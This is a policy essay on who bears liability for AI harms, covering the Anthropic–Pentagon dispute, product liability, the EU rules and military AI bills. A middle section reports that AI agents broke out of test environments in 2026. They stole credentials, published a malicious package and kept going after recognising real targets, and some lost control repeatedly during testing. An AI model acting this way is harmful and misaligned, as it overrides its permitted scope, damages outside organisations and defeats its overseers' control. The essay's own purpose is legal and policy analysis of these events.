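
The government opposed the rehearing petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the judges and the conflict with California make a rehearing more plausible than usual.

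For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while other agencies may still buy it. The government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, and both sides then asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin later issued a final judgment, which the government would also have to appeal to overturn. In mid-November, lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the judgment as a clear win for Anthropic. They also warned that the government had needed to win only once to create risks for everyone who builds on Claude.

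Neither court decided whether Claude was ready for fully autonomous weapons, or whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans on a large scale. Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that Claude was not ready, but the legal questions before her were why the government had punished the company and whether it had the power to do so. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

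The Pentagon and Anthropic both worried about Claude's reliability, the Pentagon because Claude might refuse to act when a commander needed it, and Anthropic because it might attack the wrong target. Training a model to refuse less often may make it more likely to attack the wrong target. A readiness test for weapons would have to measure both kinds of failure, but the D.C. Circuit considered only refusals.

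## Who bears the risk under each arrangement?

If Claude attacked the wrong target or refused to fire at the right one, who pays would depend on what went wrong, what the contract says, whom the injured person can sue, and whether the developer had withheld the system, restricted it or released it without limits. Neither court had to decide that question.

### Four kinds of cost

A hospital patient who receives a wrong dose is a third party who never chose the model or agreed to its terms. The hospital, as the deployer, may have to investigate the error, compensate the patient and do without the model if the developer suspends access. The developer can lose sales, pay damages and spend money on safeguards. If the developer withholds a useful model, the hospital and its patients lose the model's benefits, such as catching an allergy that a tired doctor missed.

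Patients injured by a released model can complain or sue, but the benefits lost by withholding a model are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

| Cost | Withheld | Released with restrictions | Released without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Strangers, if the system escapes a test or misusers turn to a rival model | Patients and strangers, when errors or misuse get past the limits | Patients and strangers, with no limits to protect them |
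| Harm to the deployer | None from this system | The hospital, through errors in permitted uses, mistaken refusals and suspensions | The hospital, through errors in any use its staff try |
| Legal and commercial loss | The developer loses sales and may be liable for accidents in testing | The developer pays for safeguards, loses some sales and may face claims | The developer loses the fewest sales but may face the most claims |
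| Benefits lost | Everyone the system would have helped | People whose use the developer excludes or a filter blocks by mistake | None at first, though a scandal may end the service |

A restriction can shift risk to someone else as well as reduce it. When a filter wrongly blocks a hospital's poisons unit, the developer has lowered its own legal risk, but a poisoned patient may wait longer for treatment.

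### How much more harm does withholding avoid?

Suppose people attempt *n* harmful uses of a model. Each use that goes ahead has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, so its expected loss is *pL*. Restrictions stop a share *q* of the attempts. Of the people who cannot use the model, a share *s* turn to a rival model that is just as harmful, and the rest give up.

If the developer ships the model without restrictions, the expected harm is *npL*. With restrictions, a share 1 − *q* of the attempts get through and a further share *qs* go ahead on the rival model, so the expected harm is *n*(1 − *q* + *qs*)*pL*. If the developer withholds the model, only people who switch to the rival can cause harm, and the expected harm is *nspL*.

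Withholding avoids *n*(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*pL* more harm than restricted release does. Restricted release is better overall when the benefits lost by withholding are worth more than this amount.

The next table uses invented figures: 1,000 attempts, restrictions that stop 95% of them, a 2% chance of harm from each attempt that gets through, and a loss of $5 million for each case of harm.

| Expected harm | Nobody switches (*s* = 0) | 40% switch (*s* = 0.4) |
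|---|---|---|
| Released without restrictions | $100 million | $100 million |
| Released with restrictions | $5 million | $43 million |
| Withheld | $0 | $40 million |
| Extra harm avoided by withholding instead of restricting | $5 million | $3 million |

If withholding the model would forgo benefits worth $4 million, the developer should withhold it when nobody would switch to another seller and release it with restrictions when 40% would. Developers often make this argument by saying that if they don't sell the model, somebody else will.

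But legitimate customers can switch too. If 40% of them could get the same benefit from a rival, withholding would forgo only $2.4 million, which is less than the $3 million of extra harm, so the developer should withhold. If both groups switch at the same rate, the factor 1 − *s* cancels out. Rivals strengthen the case for release only if harmful users switch more readily than legitimate ones.

The result also depends heavily on *q*, which developers know only roughly. If restrictions stop 90% of attempts instead of 95%, the extra harm doubles.

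### What the comparison leaves out

The formula covers deliberate misuse but not honest mistakes, such as a wrong dose. It also uses averages, so an expected loss of $5 million could mean a certain loss of that amount or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 billion. A developer could pay for the first loss, but the second might bankrupt it before it had compensated everyone.

The most serious omission in comparing total gains and losses is that they fall on different people. Suppose restricted release brings the developer and its customers $4 million and costs strangers $3 million. The total is $1 million higher than under withholding, but the strangers, who had no part in the decision, are $3 million worse off unless somebody compensates them.

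A developer has little financial reason to count losses it will never have to pay for. If a system would cause $3 million in harm and the developer expects courts to make it pay a tenth of that, it will compare its profit with $300,000. Liability law can correct this by making the developer pay for more of the harm, but only if victims know what happened, can prove it and can afford to sue.

### What the July 2026 intrusions cost

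A withheld model can also do harm while its developer uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that only the company used, running with reduced safeguards. Because customers had no access to that model, no usage policy or vetting scheme for them could have prevented the attack.

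A developer that withholds a model usually keeps running it. Testers often switch off the filters that customers would face, to measure everything the model can do. A withheld model may therefore have fewer protections than a released one, and people outside the company depend on the test environment to contain it.

Hugging Face suffered the intrusion and had to investigate it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to cyber security challenges. They also read some records of search queries. OpenAI found that its agents had breached four other services.

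Other companies' usage restrictions made Hugging Face's investigation of the attack harder. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, the company had to show the attacker's code to commercial AI tools, which refused to help because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions.

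OpenAI paid for its own investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had used 3 million hours of processor time on it by early August. Three infrastructure experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its research budget, in which case the investigation delayed research instead of adding to spending.

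Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing rather than suing or asking for cash, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The computing would go towards better cyber defences, so the figure does not measure Hugging Face's losses. The company has about 200 staff and can't and doesn't want to fight a long case against a leading AI developer, according to iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), which relays a CNN interview. In early August, Delangue said only that the talks were going well.

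The attack led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

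Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after it recognised that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

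The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known that they had a claim against anyone. Anthropic said it was treating the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and helping the two organisations repair the damage, but it did not mention compensation.

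### Can anyone make the developers pay?

The obvious US law to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against hacking. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether it applies to a company whose agent hacks a system without human instruction. The statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

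Schneier asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control and led to a conviction under the same act. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how far it would spread, while OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to leave the test environment.

Negligence may be a better fit, because the only fault the claimant has to show is that the company failed to take reasonable care. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that OpenAI chose to switch off its filters and run models with offensive abilities in an environment that did not contain them. But the claimant also has to show a loss, and the company best placed to do that has said it would rather cooperate.

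On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants no damages and that OpenAI calls the case meritless. The group relies partly on AB 316, a California law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

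California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

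IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, penalties of up to $2,500 per violation per defendant, and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate for OpenAI's investigation. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but the penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on either case.

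### When a hospital breaks the rules

When a developer releases a system with usage restrictions, it can cite the contract in its defence. Suppose a hospital's contract bans using the model to choose doses, but a doctor asks it for a dose anyway, and that dose injures a patient. The patient can sue the hospital for negligence, and the breach of contract will hardly help the hospital's defence. Her claim against the developer is less certain, because US product liability is mostly state law, which varies.

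To bring a product liability claim, an injured person must usually show first that the model is a product. Courts have traditionally reserved that word for tangible things and often treated software as a service, according to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025). They have begun to depart from this view. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app go ahead where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. An essay in Lawfare favours product liability claims because they focus on a product's defects instead of the developer's practices, which outsiders often cannot see.

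A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A manufacturer also has to allow for misuse that it can reasonably foresee, as a chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs. A developer that supplies a model to summarise drug charts can foresee that a busy doctor will ask it about a dose. If its contract bans using the model for dosing, the developer has practically admitted that it foresaw this.

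The ban also works as a warning, but a poor one, since few doctors will have read the contract. A message that appears when a doctor asks about a dose would warn the right person, and training the model to refuse would go further. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, says that a warning is not enough when a manufacturer could reasonably have designed the danger out. If the developer could have trained the model to refuse dosing questions at little cost, a contract clause alone may not protect it. With such a refusal in place, the developer would have a better defence against someone who spent hours defeating it.

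The developer's reason for a restriction matters more here than in contract law. If the developer says the model misses kidney disease when it proposes doses, the hospital learns about a danger and how to avoid it. An objection to denying care on grounds of cost gives the hospital no information about whether the model is safe. A developer that knows about a dangerous defect but presents the ban as a matter of principle has restricted the use without warning anyone of the danger.

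### The comparison with medicines

American doctors already prescribe medicines for uses that the manufacturer has not shown to be safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for the particular uses listed on its label. Doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other uses, which is called off-label prescribing, but the manufacturer generally may not promote those uses. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a case that included charges of off-label promotion.

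Off-label prescribing divides responsibility according to who makes each decision. The manufacturer is responsible for the label and must warn of the dangers it knows about. The doctor judges whether an off-label use suits the patient, and may be liable for malpractice if no competent doctor would have prescribed the drug that way. The patient bears the remaining risk, ideally after discussing it with the doctor.

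A developer could treat an untested use of its model in the same way. It could state that nobody has validated the model for dosing, describe the failures it knows about, and leave the decision to clinicians instead of banning the use. The hospital would gain flexibility and take on more of the risk. This arrangement suits concerns about readiness better than objections in principle, because a developer that objects to its model being used to deny care does not want to leave that choice to the hospital.

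The analogy is weaker in other respects. A regulator reviews the evidence behind a medicine's label, whereas an AI developer writes its own usage restrictions. Doctors can learn from each other's off-label experience because a medicine stays the same from year to year, but a developer may replace its model before anyone has collected the results. The risks of a medicine also fall mostly on a patient who can refuse it, while an AI system can harm people who have no say in its use, such as those near an autonomous weapon or the owners of a network that an agent attacks.

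### Who is responsible in Europe?

The EU AI Act assigns most duties for a high-risk system to its provider, which is usually the developer. Article 25 moves these duties to anyone else who changes the system's purpose. If a hospital turns a general model for summarising notes into a dosing tool that counts as high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider of that tool. It must then manage the tool's risks, document how it works and have it assessed, although it knows far less about the model than the developer does.

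The original developer normally has to help by sharing information and giving reasonable technical access, but it need not hand over the documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage restriction can therefore relieve a European developer of work as well as risk. A hospital that ignores the restriction takes on the provider's duties and gets less help in meeting them. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They are owed to regulators, so they do not settle who compensates the patient.

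The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it extends this liability to AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. It also covers psychological harm. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof too difficult. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

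Member states must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, a date the EU corrected after publication, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of the member states had published draft laws. Patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while, because an EU directive does not by itself let them sue a private company. A model already on sale also stays under the old rules, but this should matter less each month because developers replace their models so often.

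### Can terms of service shift the cost?

Developers also try to limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Business contracts often add an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse the developer if someone sues over the customer's use. Under such a clause, the hospital might end up paying damages that a patient wins from the developer.

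These terms bind only the people who accept them, and neither the patient nor Hugging Face agreed to a cap. An indemnity is also worth no more than the customer can pay, so a small clinic's promise offers little protection against a large judgment. In Europe, the revised directive stops companies from using contract terms to limit what they owe an injured person under it, though they can still agree among themselves who pays in the end.

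A California case tests how far a developer can rely on its terms against a user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In its November reply, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Raine's misuse of the product. It cited terms that forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards.

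The argument is weak if the misuse was foreseeable and the company could have detected it. OpenAI ran the service and its systems processed the conversations, so it did not have to rely on a contract alone to enforce its rules. The argument would be stronger for a developer that cannot see what its customer does, as is the case for Anthropic with Claude Gov.

At least eight states are making similar claims about the released product, suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Florida alleges the company hid serious risks while marketing ChatGPT aggressively. If a state proves that OpenAI concealed a risk, a clause telling users to take care would be a weak defense. In September 2025,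 two US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract.

### What does a military supplier owe?

US military suppliers have a defence that hospital suppliers lack. In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach but drowned when he could not get out of the helicopter. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can override such a claim.

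Goldberg Segalla's *Court Denies Aircraft Engine Manufacturer's Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes three conditions that the contractor has to meet. The government must have approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not. According to a summary by LSU Law, the defence applies only where state law would significantly conflict with federal policy. For example, if the government deliberately chose a hatch that opens outwards, a state jury should not be able to punish the contractor for building it.

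The duty to warn gives a developer a legal reason to say when its model is not ready. The Supreme Court added this condition because suppliers might otherwise gain by keeping quiet about risks. When Amodei told the Pentagon that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, he also created a record that could later protect Anthropic. A developer that had the same doubts but accepted all lawful uses without disclosing them could lose the defence.

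A general statement that a model is "not reliable enough" may not suffice if the developer knows that it often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at night, since that is what an officer most needs to know. California's standard jury instruction for claims about missing warnings, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 1247. Affirmative Defense* (2010), also protects a supplier if the government already knew of the danger, so the Pentagon's own tests could help the developer. But the developer has to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so it has less to disclose if it avoids difficult tests.

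The developer can warn the Pentagon that its model makes too many mistakes and still let the Pentagon decide whether to use it, much as a drug company warns a doctor. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it also insisted on a ban. For a developer concerned only with its own liability, a detailed warning would provide most of the protection at much less commercial risk.

The defence fits language models badly because of its other two conditions. Engineers can draw a hatch and inspect it, but nobody specifies in advance how a language model will respond to every scene. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has shown no particular interest in that feature. The Pentagon would be in much the same position if it bought a general commercial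 model for all lawful uses. Goldberg Segalla reports that, in a case about asbestos in aircraft engines, a court refused to accept the defence without a trial even though the military had bought the engines.

A supplier would have a better case if the government had asked for the feature that caused the harm. If the Pentagon required "minimal refusal rates", as the disputed OpenAI document did, and the model then carried out an order it would otherwise have refused, the supplier could argue that it built what the government wanted. But the phrase is far less precise than a drawing of a hatch, and a court might ask whether officials had studied the effects of fewer refusals.

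If the defence succeeds, the injured person may have nobody left to sue. US service members generally cannot sue their own government for injuries connected with their service. The law that lets other people claim against the government excludes wartime combat activities and harm that occurs abroad. European rules offer little more protection, since the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US military sometimes pays the families of civilians it has killed, but it decides whether to pay and how much. If an autonomous weapon mistook a family's truck for a military vehicle, any compensation could depend entirely on that decision.

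## Who should decide which uses are allowed?

People who live near an autonomous weapon have no part in the decision to use it, and neither do patients whose hospital adopts a dosing tool. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon each claimed authority over some decisions about the use of military AI. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, proposed Congress as a third candidate. He works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding.

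### The case for the developer

A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails, because it trained the model, ran the early tests and hears complaints from many users. It may know before any hospital does, for example, that the model overlooks kidney disease when it proposes doses. This supports letting the developer judge whether the model is ready, but the advantage doesn't last. Once a hospital has run the model on 30,000 of its own prescriptions, it knows more than the developer about how well the model's doses suit its patients. The developer's better knowledge also justifies a warning more easily than a ban.

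Knowing how an AI system fails does not support objecting to a use on principle. Anthropic's engineers understand Claude better than members of Congress do, but they have no special insight into how much privacy Americans should have.

Developers also appeal to responsibility for their products, which can mean two things. A developer may expect blame or a lawsuit if its model gives a wrong dose. This is a reason to exclude uses for which the model isn't ready, and it weakens if the hospital accepts the risk after a full warning. A developer may also feel responsible for what its model does when it works correctly. If the model ranks patients by cost exactly as the hospital asked, and the hospital then refuses care to those at the bottom, the developer has helped it do so. Test results and waivers don't change that, so this kind of responsibility supports objecting to the use in principle.

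A company is also free to refuse business. Castro describes the Pentagon dispute as basically a disagreement over procurement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell and on what terms. He mentions a group of robot makers that pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. A company can exclude a use for any reason, so having that freedom does not show that a particular exclusion is wise.

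Amodei's argument about purchased data rests instead on a gap in the law. If the law permits the government to buy location records because legislators never imagined that software could combine millions of them, a developer can refuse to sell for that use now, while Congress may take years to act. The argument supports only an objection in principle, since a gap in the law doesn't affect whether a model works. If Congress later debates and authorises the practice, the developer can no longer claim to be filling a gap, although it may still refuse to sell.

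Castro thinks a company that refuses to help with domestic surveillance is following "longstanding democratic guardrails" rather than inventing a principle. This argument is more convincing for unlawful surveillance than for the disputed uses, which Amodei believed were legal. By refusing those uses, a company would be deciding what the law should have been, and voters who disagree cannot remove its chief executive.

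### The case for the state

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, bases its case on that last point. It says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026) argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that decisions about fighting wars must stay with officials who are accountable under the Constitution. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

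The state's best argument for deciding which uses are allowed is that it is accountable to the public. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut off his funds. But they can hold officials to account only if they know what the Pentagon is doing. The Pentagon approved its April targeting doctrine without publishing it, and journalists had to sue to get AI contracts, which were heavily redacted. Accountability is also no reason to let the defense secretary decide instead of Congress, whose members voters elect directly.

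A military also needs a single chain of command. An officer planning a rescue might use one company's model to summarise intercepted messages and another's to compare routes. If each contract has its own exclusions, the officer may need a lawyer to work out which tasks each model may be used for. One rule for every supplier would solve this, but it would work just as well if Congress wrote it.

Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, and staff make 500 requests during an operation. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. This risk is a good reason to test for refusals and demand that the developer reduce them. It is a weaker reason to reject an exclusion that exists only in the contract, because commanders can read the contract beforehand and plan to use another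 tool.

### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu are concerned with dependence on a supplier whose rules may change. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of a decision that uses AI:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- how the system assigns tasks to models and reviewers
- which version of a model runs, and when to replace it
- what the system refuses and when it refers a case to someone senior
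- what it records
- who gives final approval

A supplier can weaken this control in five ways without meaning any harm. It can build its own limits into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, threaten to withdraw service, or leave the military unable to reconstruct why the model refused. Staff may also gradually start to plan around what the model will and won't do.

Not all of these fears apply to Claude Gov, because Anthropic's static copies already protect the Pentagon from unexpected updates. The fear of withdrawal is more realistic, since every model eventually needs a successor and the developer decides whether to supply one.

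Wei and Shu propose making every model replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks, applies limits, keeps records and asks for approval, and commercial models would plug into it. They suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that many of its systems could not easily have continued without a supplier in early 2026.

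A spare model would help with refusals too, but less so if it refuses many of the same requests. Suppose each model refuses one request in 1,000. If their refusals are independent, both will refuse the same request only once in a million. Over 500 requests, the chance that at least one goes unanswered falls from 39% with one model to 0.05% with two. But developers train their models on similar material to refuse similar things. If the second model refuses half of what the first one refuses, the chance falls only to about 22%. The military would also have to test the spare as thoroughly as the original, and again after each new version.

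The paper reports no experiments and promotes its authors' own design without disclosing the details, so it cannot show that such a system would work in the field. Its argument is still useful, and helps Anthropic more than the authors' concern with supplier control might suggest. If the Pentagon could replace Claude in a day, it would have little reason to make Anthropic drop its two exclusions. The state can keep control over its decisions if it can switch suppliers, without controlling what each supplier agrees to sell.

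The Pentagon's rules also change. In May, Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected policy on autonomy to change more often than before, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore agrees in advance to whatever a later policy or law permits, which exposes it to the same kind of risk the military worries about when it depends on a developer's changing rules.

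### Can both sides walk away?

Castro's answer to most of this is that the government can buy from somebody else and the company can decline the sale. He thought the trouble began when the Pentagon threatened to use the supply chain designation and the Defense Production Act to win an argument over contract terms. Congress created those powers for real security weaknesses and emergencies.

The government quickly found other suppliers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the excluded uses but could not stop the government from using other companies' models for them.

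This is a bigger problem for a company that thinks a technology is unready than for one that objects to a use in principle. A company that thinks mass surveillance is wrong achieves some of its aim by not taking part. But if Anthropic is right that no current frontier model is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a rival's model would be dangerous too, and Anthropic's refusal wouldn't protect the people near the weapon. They might be worse off if the military turned to a supplier that tested or disclosed less. A developer that believes the whole technology is unready therefore needs a rule that also covers its competitors.

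A developer will find it harder to withdraw its product once customers depend on it. Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business", so on his view Anthropic could have withheld Claude from the Pentagon entirely, but could not deliver it with two exclusions. This position makes more sense if a product is hard to remove once it is in use, even though a customer normally prefers a restricted product to none and the Pentagon valued Claude for work that both sides approved of. A supplier that refuses in the third year can disrupt operations, while the customer would have been free to build around another model if the supplier had refused at the start.

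In this case, however, Anthropic had the two limits from the start, and the Pentagon asked to change the terms, although O'Neill writes that the company "later objected to certain categories of use". The worry about embedded suppliers is a good reason to prevent surprise restrictions, but a much weaker reason to cancel restrictions the buyer accepted when it signed.

Some of the best evidence of how hard Claude is to remove comes from Anthropic's supporters. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) says that companies use Claude to write and test code throughout their products, and that a contractor often cannot tell which lines came from Claude. The four trade associations behind the brief, whose members include many government contractors, wanted to show the D.C. Circuit how much damage the designation was doing. But if Claude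 is that hard to remove, the Pentagon is right to worry about depending on it.

The associations mainly objected that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding about national security. They argued that if an agency can do that, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. MacKenzie, in *Judge slams Pentagon’s sanctioning of US firm*, quotes Morgan Plummer of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who similarly said the designation was a warning to companies not to refuse unrestricted access.

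Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. They have a less obvious commercial interest than the associations, whose members sell to the Pentagon under their own terms. But someone can support Anthropic in court without agreeing that developers should set military policy. The associations asked the judges to cancel the designation, which would still have left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

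### Making policy by contract

A procurement contract is a reasonable way to settle prices, delivery dates and security requirements, but a poor way to decide how the state may watch its citizens or use lethal force, because the people most affected are not parties to it. If the Pentagon analyses an American's location records, that person can't enforce OpenAI's surveillance clause in court and probably can't read all of it.

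The rules also differ by supplier. OpenAI's published wording on domestic surveillance is firmer than Google's reported wording, and xAI has published nothing. An analyst could therefore face different limits on the same records depending on which model they use. Those differences reflect what each company wanted, how much the Pentagon needed its model, and how hard both sides bargained, rather than any plan to protect the public.

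Contracts can also change quickly and privately. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days of public criticism. The new wording was better, but the same two parties could weaken it just as quickly, and they could avoid criticism by not announcing the change.

Even so, contracts are quick to write and can be specific. Congress could not have written a rule for Claude Gov within weeks of its release, and any statute would leave details for the parties to settle. The criticism is most convincing when a contract is the only limit on a practice that affects people who aren't party to it.

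Procurement law does not settle whether a supplier may insist on excluding certain uses. The trade associations point out that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products on commercial terms where practicable. Agencies are supposed to add only clauses that law or executive orders require, or that fit standard commercial practice. Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract is hard to reconcile with this preference unless the government can show that such clauses are standard, which may be easier now that eight companies have accepted similar language. But a preference for commercial terms doesn't oblige an agency to accept every term a seller proposes.

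*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the House of Representatives has proposed limiting which clauses the Pentagon can add to contracts for commercial products. The limit might give developers more bargaining power, depending on which clauses it covers.

### What Congress is considering

The main legislation is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), in which Congress sets defence policy each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next NDAA on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

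The draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by changing its own policy. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, controllers must get adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

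These rules would address some of the developers' concerns about readiness if the Pentagon had the staff to apply them. The committee assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

The draft would not have ended the dispute with Anthropic. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's exclusion of those weapons would still be stricter than the law. Its limits on domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

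Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, would create a list of high-consequence uses, including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and some analysis of people inside the United States. Before the military put a listed use into operation, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that testing and legal review were complete.

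The Pentagon would also have to document the system's known failures and assumptions, much as a developer does in a safety case. It would normally notify Congress 15 days before the first use in each category and name the people accountable for it, but in extraordinary circumstances it could notify Congress up to 48 hours afterwards. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the bill would cover a language model that recommends targets from an intelligence office, which is closer to how the military is likely to use such models first.

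A narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, deals with what suppliers must report. Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced it on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The bill was still in committee in October.

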